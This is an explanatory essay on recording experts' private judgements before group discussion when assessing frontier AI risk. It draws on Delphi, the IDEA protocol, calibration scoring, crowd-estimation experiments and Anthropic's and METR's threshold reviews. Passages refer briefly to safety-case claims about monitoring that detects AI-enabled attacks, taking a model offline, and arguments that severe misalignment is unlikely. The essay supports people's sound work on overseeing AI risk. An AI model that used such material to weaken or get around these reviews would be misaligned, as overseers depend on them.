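# Recording Independent Expert Judgements of AI Safety Before Group Discussion

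## What reviewers of AI safety are asked to judge

Before an AI company releases a new model, it has to decide how dangerous the model is. It uses automated tests for part of this assessment and relies on experts for the rest. Biologists, security researchers and the company's own engineers study what the model can do, then estimate how much it would help an attacker or how likely a safeguard is to fail. The organisers of such a review can let the experts talk before they answer, or have each expert write down an answer and their confidence in it before hearing anyone else's. An answer recorded this second way is a first-pass judgement.

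The practice comes from expert elicitation, which uses fixed procedures to get numerical judgements from experts when data are lacking. The nuclear power industry has long used it, and some AI safety researchers have begun to borrow it. People who study these procedures disagree about whether to follow the private answers with a discussion, average them with a formula, or report them separately. They also disagree about whether experts' initial confidence is a good indication of who is right. Most of the evidence comes from outside AI safety, because researchers need known right answers to settle these questions, and AI safety has few.

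### Four kinds of judgement

The most ambitious judgement a reviewer can give is a probability of harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) treat risk as the product of how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the chance that the whole sequence succeeds, and the size of the harm. For cyberattacks, they ask experts to estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each tactic works, and the damage from a successful attack. The experts estimate these first for attackers with little or no AI, then for attackers using a model that has reached a given benchmark score. Comparing the two gives the uplift, which is how much using the AI system increases a person's chance of causing harm. An expert might estimate, for example, the chance that an AI-assisted criminal group gets past a particular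 defence, giving a most likely value and a range around it.

Other reviewers rate what a model produces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document published with the model in September, describes how experts in chemical and biological defence worked out catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and then scored them for uplift and feasibility. The uplift scale ran from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight on the level of a world-leading expert), and the feasibility scale from 0 to 3. The biologists' median uplift score was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Some of this wide gap may come from the scenarios, since each expert scored one built in their own sessions.

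A reviewer may also have to judge whether a claim in a safety case is true. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety case about cyber misuse, which includes the claim that incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day. The reviewer looks at the evidence and states a probability that the claim is true. Developers often use words instead. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the argument about misaligned models includes the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

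Reviewers are also asked to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that a developer's policy names in advance and that triggers extra safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model reaches once it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concludes that it had not, but acknowledges that the case for this conclusion was weaker than for any earlier model. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests that Anthropic had built to rule the threshold out. In one test, with an experimental setup, it made a piece of code 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold gain. Because the tests could no longer rule the threshold out, the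 decision rested mainly on the opinions of sixteen members of staff.

### Why small errors of confidence matter

A safety case needs many claims to hold at once, so small doubts about individual claims add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues analyse a fragment of a safety case which concludes that the operator can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three claims based on evidence support this conclusion: monitoring catches the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five, and the operator switches the system off within one more. Each has a side-claim that the evidence supports it, and a fourth side-claim is that the three claims together are enough for the conclusion. Somebody therefore has to supply seven probabilities, one for each claim and side-claim.

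Suppose all seven components must be true and are independent, meaning that learning whether some are true does not change the probability of the others. The probability of the conclusion is the product of their probabilities. If each has the same probability *p*, an overall confidence of 95% requires *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* is 0.9927. A more cautious method adds the probabilities that each component is false and subtracts the total from one: 1 − 7(1 − *p*) = 0.95, so *p* is 0.9929. Under both methods, each component needs a probability of about 99.3%. The same two formulas give the following results for other values.

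| Confidence in each of the seven | Overall, by product | Overall, by sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 98% | 87% | 86% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |

A reviewer who gives a claim a 99% probability when 95% would be right is off by four points, and few colleagues would argue over the difference. But if a conclusion depends on seven independent claims all being true, making that error on each one raises the conclusion's estimated probability from 70% to 93%. The phrase "very unlikely" could describe either a 1% or a 5% chance that a claim is false.

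Multiplying the confidence levels assumes that the components are independent, which is doubtful in this example. Barrett and colleagues point out that the monitoring, the revision of the safety case and the shutdown may all depend on the same budget, people and research, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. The product is then too low. If all seven components always succeeded or failed together, 95% confidence in each would be enough. Adding up the doubts is safer because it gives a minimum for the overall confidence however the claims are related, but that minimum can be too low to be useful. With illustrative values of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three evidence-based claims, it falls below zero, while the product is about 20%. Both methods also penalise thoroughness. A case with fourteen equally doubtful components would need about 99.6% confidence in each, even if it were longer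 only because it was more careful. Barrett and colleagues therefore treat such totals with caution and think much of the benefit comes from making developers search for doubts.

Independence between reviewers is a separate condition, which means that knowing one reviewer's error would not help predict another's. For example, seven reviewers who all trained on the same cases may all give probabilities that are too high.

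### How developers and evaluators collect judgements

According to Murray and colleagues, who cite the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among others, developers set capability thresholds, attach safeguards to each and test models against them. Their description does not cover how an individual's opinion enters the decision. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidance on how a developer should assess confidence in a safety case.

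The Opus 4.6 card describes how the decision is made. Specialist teams test the model and write a report, which a separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviews and criticises. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decide. The review is a real check, but the reviewers are responding to a report that already contains a conclusion rather than making a first judgement of their own.

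The staff survey comes closer. Anthropic asked the sixteen staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that Opus 4.6, with better tooling and within three months, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Some of those last five had given other answers that fitted badly with this one, such as that the model could not handle week-long tasks even with help, and Anthropic contacted all five. Anthropic reports that each of them either had had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. The card's headline result is that 0 of 16 believed the model met the threshold, but Anthropic also published the first answers, so readers can see that the count was originally five.

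METR, an outside organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the survey with access to its questions. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults. The lowest probability option was "<50%", so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 45%. The survey's title and opening lines told staff that it would help to rule the threshold in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, and one of the five never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it saw only summaries of them, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication. METR recommended using a larger sample, wording the survey neutrally, and either adding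 an option such as "<1%" or letting employees give any percentage.

Neither the card's account of the survey nor METR's review mentions whether the sixteen had discussed the question before they answered. This matters because sixteen colleagues who have discussed a question provide fewer than sixteen independent opinions. Anthropic put a similar question to eighteen staff about its next model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, a web summary of that model's system card, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher and four gave it an even chance of doing so within three months. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic plotted each outside expert's rating as a separate dot, but the accompanying description does not state whether the experts scored before or after any discussion. By contrast, Murray and colleagues follow the IDEA protocol, in which experts estimate privately,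 discuss, and then estimate privately again.

### Measuring accuracy

The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of answers that prove right. It ignores confidence, so a confident wrong answer counts the same as a hesitant one. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, takes confidence into account. It is the squared difference between the stated probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer proved right and 0 if it proved wrong, so lower scores are better.

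A reviewer who says 90% and is right scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the same reviewer says 90% on the next question and is wrong, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, which brings the average to 0.41. That is worse than the 0.25 the reviewer would have scored by answering 50% both times. A reviewer who always says 90% and is right nine times in ten averages 0.09.

A single score, such as the Brier score, combines two skills. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that prove right. Discrimination is how well higher confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Two reviewers might each judge ten claims and get the same seven right. Anna says 70% every time, so her calibration is perfect but she shows no discrimination. Ben says 95% on the seven he gets right and 80% on the three he gets wrong. He is badly overconfident, averaging about 90% confidence with 70%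 correct, but his discrimination is perfect. Their Brier scores are close, at 0.21 for Anna and 0.19 for Ben. A manager who knew Ben's record could keep only his correct answers by discarding those below 95%, but no adjustment to Anna's figures would identify her errors.

Reviewers deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold need discrimination, the ability to tell models that have crossed it from those that have not. Reviewers judging a safety case with seven components need calibration, at a level that is very hard to demonstrate. A reviewer who states 99.3% confidence and is right that often will be wrong about 7 times in 1,000. One who states the same confidence but is right 98% of the time will be wrong 20 times, and telling the two apart takes hundreds of settled judgements. METR doubted that Anthropic's staff were calibrated even on a much coarser question, because its own trials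 of developer productivity had found that people judge AI's effect on their work poorly. Nobody could have checked the staff's calibration with a Brier score, because they gave answers like "<50%" instead of exact probabilities.

### Which judgements anyone can check later

All of these measures can be calculated only when we know what turned out to be true. We can find this out for some claims in a safety case. For example, an operator can run a drill and time how long it takes to switch a system off. The claim that monitoring detects all novel attacks is harder to check, because one missed attack would refute it, but an attack that nobody noticed would not be recorded in the log.

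Reviewers' ratings of a model's output can be checked in part. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found quantities wrong by a factor of ten and dose figures that proved to be guesses, and other experts can verify errors like these. Nobody will carry out a weapons plan to see whether it works from start to finish, but controlled trials can serve as a substitute. In one trial, experts with doctorates wrote protocols for reconstructing a virus with help from Opus 4.6. They made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18, and Anthropic would have treated an average below 1.8 as a warning sign. Reviewers could predict the average before such a trial and be scored on their predictions afterwards. They would still have to judge what the result implies for the real world, and Anthropic writes that it is not sure how uplift in an evaluation carries over.

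Estimates of the probability of real harm are the hardest judgements to check against outcomes. Murray and colleagues say that there is too little data on harm traceable to AI to validate their models, except for biological weapons, where the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper limit. Rarity also makes forecasts hard to tell apart. If one reviewer gives a catastrophe a 1% chance this year and another gives it 0.01%, a year without one gives both Brier scores near zero, although their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. A warning may also lead a developer to add safeguards, and the absence of harm is then weak evidence about whether the warning was right.

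Threshold judgements fall in between. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the original risk report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and from months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. This later evidence is a partial check on what the sixteen staff said. Such a check works best when the model falls well short of the threshold, and it depends on the question staying the same. But Anthropic had revised the threshold by August. In September, for Mythos 5.1, it was asking whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress, and whether the model could stand in for its researchers, especially senior ones.

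In November the revised question produced two answers within two days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. An amended share prospectus filed the next day said that the company had met it, because of what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. The blogger Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes the system card's conclusion. He cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3, though he grants that the figure refers to a different internal model. That estimate does not settle whether the pace has doubled, so even a measurement taken for this purpose does not give the reviewers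 of Mythos 5.2 a right answer to score against.

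## The case for private judgements before discussion

When nobody can check an answer afterwards, a decision-maker has to judge it largely by how the experts reached it. Many researchers who design procedures for expert groups favour the same sequence. Before any discussion, each expert privately writes down an initial judgement with reasons. The group then sees all the answers without names and discusses them, and each expert answers again in private.

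### What private answers guard against

The first people to speak in an ordinary meeting have a lot of influence. Suppose a head of security opens a review by saying that a new model would be little help to attackers. An engineer who has watched the model find a serious flaw may decide that the flaw must have been minor. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, call this an informational cascade, in which people doubt their own view because it differs from what others have said, and may never mention their evidence for it. In a reputational cascade, the engineer may still think the flaw is serious but keep quiet to avoid hostility or damage to their reputation. The minutes would show agreement in both cases.

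Junior people are more likely to stay silent in front of senior colleagues. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which senior people often dominated groups even though junior members were often more accurate. A majority can have the same effect. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, cites Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which group pressure distorted individuals' judgements. An engineer who answers in private before the meeting has not yet heard the head of security or counted how many colleagues agree. Answering in private doesn't remove the influence of views the engineer already knew the boss held, or correct mistakes that the whole panel shares.

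Private answers also bring out misunderstandings. Two reviewers might agree that a safeguard is "unlikely" to fail when one is thinking of the next day and the other of the next year. They might not notice this in discussion, but if they have written down 1% and 30%, somebody will ask why. The gap may instead come from evidence that only one of them has. Groups often spend their time discussing what everyone already knows, and so miss answers that require combining what each member knows separately.

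Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022), in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, apply this argument to scientific journals. They want reviewers to explain their reasoning before seeing anyone else's, then question one another. The editor could then see how well each reviewer's reasons stood up to criticism, and which disagreements were trivial and which were fundamental. Marcoci and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the benefits found in other settings carry over to peer review.

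An organiser who keeps both rounds of answers also has a record of who changed their mind, by how much, and what reason they gave. If a reviewer cuts an estimate from 20% to 5% and cites a new test result, an outsider can look up the result. If the reviewer gives no reason, the outsider knows to be more careful with the new figure. Wintle and colleagues add that people take more of the available evidence into account when they have to explain how they reached a judgement. Holding them responsible for the outcome can have the opposite effect and make their judgements more erratic.

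### From RAND to the IDEA protocol

The practice grew out of work at RAND, a Californian research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. RAND's early studies examined statistical ways to combine experts' opinions. Dalkey recounts that in 1953 he and Olaf Helmer added repeated rounds of questions, with controlled feedback between them. This became the Delphi method. Dalkey and Helmer described its aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts" in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963).

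In *Delphi*, Dalkey (1967) explains each part of the method's design as a remedy for a fault in committees. A committee tends to adopt the view of whoever talks most, and studies had found no significant link between a person's influence on the group and their competence. Delphi participants therefore answer separately and do not learn who gave which answer. A photograph of one RAND experiment, published by the operations research society INFORMS, shows them sitting in separate cubicles. Committees also produce a lot of irrelevant or repetitive talk, so the experimenters control what participants receive between rounds, which is usually a summary. Because committees encourage compromise, the experimenters take a statistic, typically the median, as the group's answer, so participants do not have to agree.

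A typical exercise begins with a questionnaire asking for numbers, such as the dates by which certain technologies will exist. The experimenters send back the median and the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers), and invite everyone to revise their answers. In later rounds, people whose answers are still far from the median have to justify them. The experimenters summarise these justifications, send them round, collect counter-arguments and ask for new estimates. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires.

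Opinions usually converge during such an exercise, and Dalkey saw three possible causes: social pressure, second thoughts and new information. He could not tell how much each contributed. In one RAND experiment, people who answered the same questions twice without feedback converged about as much on most questions as people who saw the group's answers. Convergence is therefore poor evidence that the experts have learned from one another. The rule about justifying outlying answers may also increase convergence, since an expert can avoid the extra work by moving towards the middle.

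Users of Delphi have also differed over whether agreement is the goal. Dalkey wrote that a spread of opinion in the final round was normal. But Sutherland's 2022 handbook *Transforming Conservation*, which includes Wintle and colleagues' chapter, tells organisers to run more rounds until they reach "the desired level of consensus". RAND itself published Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which called the method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

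In the early 1970s, Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq developed the nominal group technique. A facilitator poses a problem to people in one room, who write down ideas in silence. They then take turns presenting their ideas while the facilitator lists them and nobody comments. Next, the group discusses each idea, and anyone can explain or defend it, so its author does not have to. Finally, each person privately scores or votes on the ideas, and the group chooses the one with the highest rating. The technique is better suited to producing options than to estimating numbers. An AI developer could use it to list the ways a safeguard might fail before asking anyone how probable each one is. The name can be confusing because psychologists also use "nominal group" for people who never interact and whose answers a researcher averages.

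The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) combines private rounds like Delphi's with a real discussion. Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea, Victoria Hemming and colleagues developed it in the 2010s for estimating quantities and probabilities, and it gives experts more detailed guidance than Delphi does on how to state them. Conservation scientists were using it years before Murray and colleagues applied it to AI risk.

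### IDEA step by step

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) used the protocol to predict fourteen quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, including the number of turtle strandings and the density of crown-of-thorns starfish. In the first round, 76 people answered remotely, in eight groups of nine or ten, and 58 of them completed the second round. The usual advice is to recruit eight to twelve people per group because some will drop out.

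Hemming and colleagues began with a teleconference to explain the exercise's purpose and instructions. Fewer than half of those who had signed up joined the call, so they also sent everyone written instructions. They gave background data only where it was public and the question would have been unclear without it, because people tend to stick close to any number they have just seen. A briefing can also improve the questions. In *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, which used IDEA, the organisers presented their draft groupings of species at an online meeting and often changed them after hearing from the experts.

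Participants in the reef study then had two weeks to investigate the questions and return private estimates, with any comments on their reasoning. The organisers circulated these comments with a graph for each question, which showed the group's average and each member's best guess and interval under a participant number. The answers to two questions varied so widely that the organisers rechecked the wording and found it ambiguous, although the agencies that collected the data had already checked it. The organisers clarified both questions before the discussion.

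The discussion lasted ten days. Participants sent comments to Hemming, the facilitator, who circulated them to the group each day. On the starfish question, she asked to hear from people with low estimates and people with high ones. Two participants needed only a chance to look again to correct their errors. One had written 60 starfish per survey tow by mistake and changed it to 0.6. The other had been wrong about which town the reef was near and lowered their best guess to 4. A third participant pointed out that the previous year's count was 0.05 and expected an increase, but not a tenfold one. The survey later found 0.14.

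An IDEA facilitator also asks people to consider why they might be wrong, and makes clear that they do not need to agree. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups had to choose the best candidate for a job. Before discussion, 11% of members had the right answer. Afterwards, 67% had it in groups that the experimenters had primed to think critically, compared with 22% in groups primed to seek consensus.

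After the discussion, each participant estimated again in private on a blank form. Someone who had given way out of politeness during the discussion could still enter their original number. Of the 58 people who took part, 45 changed at least one estimate, and the rest confirmed that they had reviewed their estimates and wanted to keep them. Hemming and colleagues report that the second round improved judgements further, though not every revision brought an answer closer to the truth.

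In the last step, mathematical aggregation, the organisers average the best guesses, the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, usually giving every expert equal weight. Suppose three reviewers estimate the share of attacks that would get past a safeguard. Their best guesses are 30%, 5% and 40%, and their intervals are 16.7–56.7%, 2–10% and 25–60%. The group's answer is 25%, with an interval from about 15% to 42%. The second reviewer's entire interval lies below the group's. Publishing the individual estimates as well would let decision-makers see this disagreement, which the group's answer hides.

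### The four questions

For each quantity, Hemming and colleagues asked participants for four numbers:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Reviewers give their bounds before their best guess because people who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it and adjust too little in either direction, which makes the interval too narrow. Asking for each bound separately also encourages reviewers to think about different evidence. They have to consider what would make the safeguard work well to estimate the lowest plausible failure rate, and then what would make it work badly to estimate the highest.

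The fourth question, on confidence, comes last because people are poor at giving an interval that matches a requested level of confidence. When researchers ask for a range that is 90% certain to contain the answer, the range typically contains it half the time or less. According to Wintle and colleagues, this is partly because people give intervals of much the same width whatever level of confidence researchers request. People are much less overconfident when they judge the chance that an existing interval contains the answer, so experts give their interval first and then judge it. However, people are better at judging someone else's interval than their own, which is what the experts judge here.

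The format works best for quantities that someone can eventually measure, such as the share of attacks that get through. For the probability of a single event, organisers often ask only for the two bounds and the best guess. The event will either happen or not, so nobody can check later whether the interval contained the true probability.

### Putting intervals on the same scale

Because experts choose their own confidence levels, their intervals are not directly comparable. One reviewer's range may carry 60% confidence and another's 95%. Before displaying the answers, the organisers convert them all to one level, usually 80% or 90%. Hemming and colleagues used 80%, with a simple linear rule. If *b* is the best guess, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper bounds, and *m* is the stated confidence in per cent, then:

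- new lower bound = *b* − (*b* − *l*) × 80/*m*
- new upper bound = *b* + (*u* − *b*) × 80/*m*

Suppose the reviewer above, whose best guess was 30%, originally gave bounds of 20% and 50% with 60% confidence. The multiplier is 80/60, or 1.33. The lower bound moves from 10 points below the best guess to 13.3 points below, which is 16.7%. The upper bound moves from 20 points above to 26.7 points above, which is 56.7%. The best guess does not change. At other levels of confidence, the same bounds would give the following results.

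| Stated confidence | Converted 80% interval |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14.0% to 62.0% |
| 60% | 16.7% to 56.7% |
| 80% | 20.0% to 50.0% |
| 95% | 21.6% to 46.8% |

The rule assumes that confidence grows in proportion to the width of the interval. In the example, the reviewer spread 60% confidence over 30 points, or 2% for each point. At the same rate, the extra 20% of confidence adds 10 points, divided between the two sides in the same proportion as before. At 100% confidence, the interval would run from 13.3% to 63.3%, as if no value outside it were possible.

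Most people's uncertainty tails off more gradually than that. If the reviewer's beliefs followed a bell-shaped curve, stretched further above the best guess than below it, the 80% interval would run from about 15% to 60%. That is close to the linear result, and Hemming and colleagues say that in their experience other methods make little difference to the graphs or the discussions that follow. The choice matters more when the organiser wants very high confidence. At 95%, the upper bound would be about 62% under the linear rule and 77% under the curve, so a safety reviewer concerned with the worst case should not rely on the linear figure.

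The rule can also produce impossible values. A reviewer with a best guess of 10%, bounds of 2% and 30%, and 50% confidence would get a converted lower bound of −2.8%. Hemming and colleagues cut such intervals off at the limit, here zero. Participants saw their converted intervals next to the originals and, in the second round, could change any that did not match their beliefs.

However the organiser converts the intervals, the four questions do not specify whether a best guess is the most likely value, the midpoint of the expert's beliefs or their average. They also do not specify where the remaining probability lies. Our reviewer's other 40% could be split between values below 20% and values above 50%, or it could all be above 50%, which would be much worse news about the safeguard. Hemming and colleagues note that the organiser could ask more questions to find out.

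### Four choices that people confuse

An organiser who asks for "independent" judgements could mean several things. Most designs depend on four choices, which the organiser can make separately.

One choice is whether to record experts' answers before discussion. If experts are only asked to think about the question in advance, nobody else can reconstruct their initial views after the meeting, and the experts themselves may not remember them accurately. A form filled in after an hour's debate doesn't solve this problem, because it records their views after the debate rather than their initial ones.

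It also matters whether experts give their answers privately or publicly. A show of hands produces a record, but people can look around before they raise theirs. The simplest fix that Wintle and colleagues suggest is for everyone to write down a score without showing it and then read it out in turn. The people who speak last then can't adapt their answers without contradicting what they wrote.

Those scores are private at first but not anonymous, because everyone later hears who gave which score. To hide the names, Wintle and colleagues suggest collecting scores on cards, written with identical pens, or through an online form. Scores can stay anonymous even when people discuss the issues openly. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues, participants discussed the issues in a workshop, but their scores were anonymous in both rounds. The organiser can also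 know the names while the group does not. Anthropic could follow up its staff survey only because it knew who had given which answer. Marcoci and colleagues suggest revealing reviewers' names at the end, so that reviewers remain accountable but their status doesn't affect the discussion.

The remaining choice is whether experts can revise their first answers. In the Classical Model, an older protocol that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, each expert usually makes only one estimate. IDEA allows one revision, and Delphi may allow several. The organiser can keep the original answers even when experts revise them. If the organiser overwrites the first round with the second, the panel can still correct its mistakes, but nobody can see afterwards whether a dissenting reviewer was persuaded or gave in.

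## The case for averaging without discussion

Once every reviewer has written down an answer, the organiser could skip the meeting and average the answers. People who favour this argue that averaging partly cancels out mistakes, but only if reviewers make different ones, and that colleagues who talk to each other begin to make the same mistakes. On this view, a meeting would remove much of the benefit of having a panel.

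### How much an average gains

A reviewer's answer is the truth plus an error. Suppose each reviewer's errors have variance *s*² (a measure of how widely they scatter), and any two reviewers' errors have correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. To find the variance of the average of *n* answers, add up the variances and the overlaps between reviewers, then divide by *n*². There are *n* variances of *s*², and *n*(*n* − 1) overlaps of *rs*², so:

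variance of the average = [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Adding reviewers shrinks only the part divided by *n*. The table gives the variance of the average as a fraction of one reviewer's.

| Reviewers | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
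| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging seven reviewers' judgements reduces the variance to 0.40 of a single reviewer's, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to about 0.31. The seven are equivalent to 2.5 independent reviewers (1/0.40), and a panel of any size with that correlation is equivalent to at most about 3.3.

The formula also leaves out any bias that all the reviewers share, which averaging does not reduce. If *b* is the shared bias, the average squared error of the panel's answer is *b*² + *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). Suppose a briefing leads every reviewer to put a safeguard's failure rate 8 points too low, and individual errors scatter around that bias with a standard deviation of 10 points. One reviewer is then typically off by 12.8 points, the average of seven reviewers by 10.2, and the average of a hundred by 9.7. Even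 the average of an unlimited number of independent reviewers would be off by 8.

Reviewers who trained on the same cases and read the same briefing are likely to make highly correlated errors and share a bias. An organiser with seven of them gains little by hiring 93 more. Choosing seven people from different backgrounds instead, so that the correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.1, would cut the variance to 0.23, lower than with a hundred similar reviewers. The sixteen Anthropic staff who judged Opus 4.6 would be worth about three independent reviewers at a correlation of 0.3, and fewer than two at 0.6. These correlations are only illustrative, and measuring the real one requires questions with known answers, because errors can't be calculated without them.

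The organiser can't detect shared errors from how much the reviewers disagree, because these errors move all the answers together. The expected variance among the answers is therefore only *s*²(1 − *r*), and the usual margin of error is based on that variance divided by *n*. For seven reviewers with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 0.10*s*² when the true variance of the average is 0.40*s*², so the margin of error is half as wide as it should be. For a hundred reviewers with the same correlation, it is more than six times too narrow.

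### What happens when people see each other's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how much seeing other people's estimates harms a group's accuracy. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve, in separate cubicles, and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006. Each student answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's individual estimates on another two, and nothing on the remaining two. The students earned money for getting within 40% of the truth and more for getting closer, but nothing for agreeing with one another.

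When students saw other people's estimates, their own became much less diverse, but the error of the group's average didn't change significantly. It fell slightly, especially when students saw the average, but Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to their study design. They showed students the arithmetic mean, which a few enormous guesses had made too high, and measured accuracy with the geometric mean, which was a little too low. The feedback therefore happened to move the group's estimates in the right direction.

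So the experiment did not show that influence makes the average worse. An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use helps to explain what did happen. For any set of answers to one question,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity

where diversity is the variance of the answers around their own average. Take the three reviewers from the previous section, whose best guesses were 30%, 5% and 40%, and suppose the truth is 20%. Their squared errors average 241.7 and their diversity is 216.7, which leaves 25, the square of the average's 5-point error. If all three now move to the average of 25%, diversity falls to zero and the average is still 5 points off. Each individual's squared error is now 25 as well, so on the whole they have become more accurate. The same thing must have happened in Zurich if diversity fell and the group's error did not rise. Becker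 (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, reports that a reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed it.

Feedback did harm by making the answers look more reliable than they were. Lorenz and colleagues sorted each group's twelve estimates and counted how far in from the ends the truth lay, from 6 (in the middle) to 0 (outside the range). Feedback lowered this count by about one. It also left students more confident than those who received none, although their groups had not become more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger for crowds that start with a bias, where people gather more tightly around the wrong value and the result can look like agreement. A decision-maker who saw only the fifth round would have twelve similar, confident answers but less reason to trust their range than before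 the feedback.

This is good evidence for keeping the first answers, but weaker evidence against discussion, because the students exchanged only numbers and couldn't share reasons or facts that others lacked. Lorenz and colleagues also point out that they deliberately left out authority and group pressure, so a real meeting could do more good or more harm than the feedback in their experiment did.

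The choice of average also matters in their data. The true population density of Switzerland was 184 people per square kilometre. The arithmetic mean of the students' first answers was 2,644, the geometric mean (which averages the logarithms) was 132, and the median was 130. Across the six questions, the arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21.3% of cases. On a logarithmic scale, the figure was 77.1%. Estimates of the number of attackers or the damage from an attack can also span several orders of magnitude. An organiser who averages them without discussion has to choose the formula carefully, because nobody will be able to question a wild answer. If eight people in a group of nine had given the correct answer of 0.14 starfish per tow and the ninth had given the reef study's mistaken answer of 60, the mean would have been 6.8 and the median 0.14.

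### When influence improves the average

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, challenged the view that influence undermines a group's estimate. In their experiment, which Becker's dissertation describes in full, 1,360 people recruited online estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They worked in groups of forty and answered three times. In thirteen groups, everyone had the same number of neighbours and saw those neighbours' average estimate between rounds. In another thirteen, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else. People in the eight control groups did not see anyone else's estimates.

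In the groups with equal connections, the spread of estimates shrank by 43%, much as in Zurich, but the average person's error fell by 23% and the error of the group's mean fell by 10%. The mean did not improve significantly in the control groups. Becker attributes the gain to people whose first estimates were more accurate. They tended to revise less, even after he allowed for how far their estimates were from their neighbours', and so they drew the others' estimates towards their own. He also argues from simulations that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a gain of this kind.

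The groups with one central person did not reliably improve. The error of the group's mean fell by 43% when that person's first estimate was on the same side of the mean as the truth, and rose by 19% when it was on the other side. If everyone on a panel follows the head of security, discussion could likewise make the panel's average more or less accurate, depending on that person's first estimate.

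The 10% gain is also uncertain. In a second experiment in the dissertation, on financial forecasts, individuals again became more accurate after seeing each other's estimates, but the group's mean did not. Becker allows that the forecasts could have been too noisy to show a weak effect. The two experiments support the modest claim that exchanging numbers on equal terms usually helps individuals but may not improve the group's mean.

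Later work tried to predict when influence would help. The modelling paper *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already called this question ill-defined in general, because the answer depends on how diverse and how accurate the group is at the start. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, turned this into a rule for discussions. They assume that talkative or persuasive people gain extra influence regardless of their accuracy. If so, the chance that a dominant person pulls the average towards the truth is roughly the share of the group whose answers lie on the same side of the average as the truth. Discussion should tend to help when that share is above half and harm when it is below.

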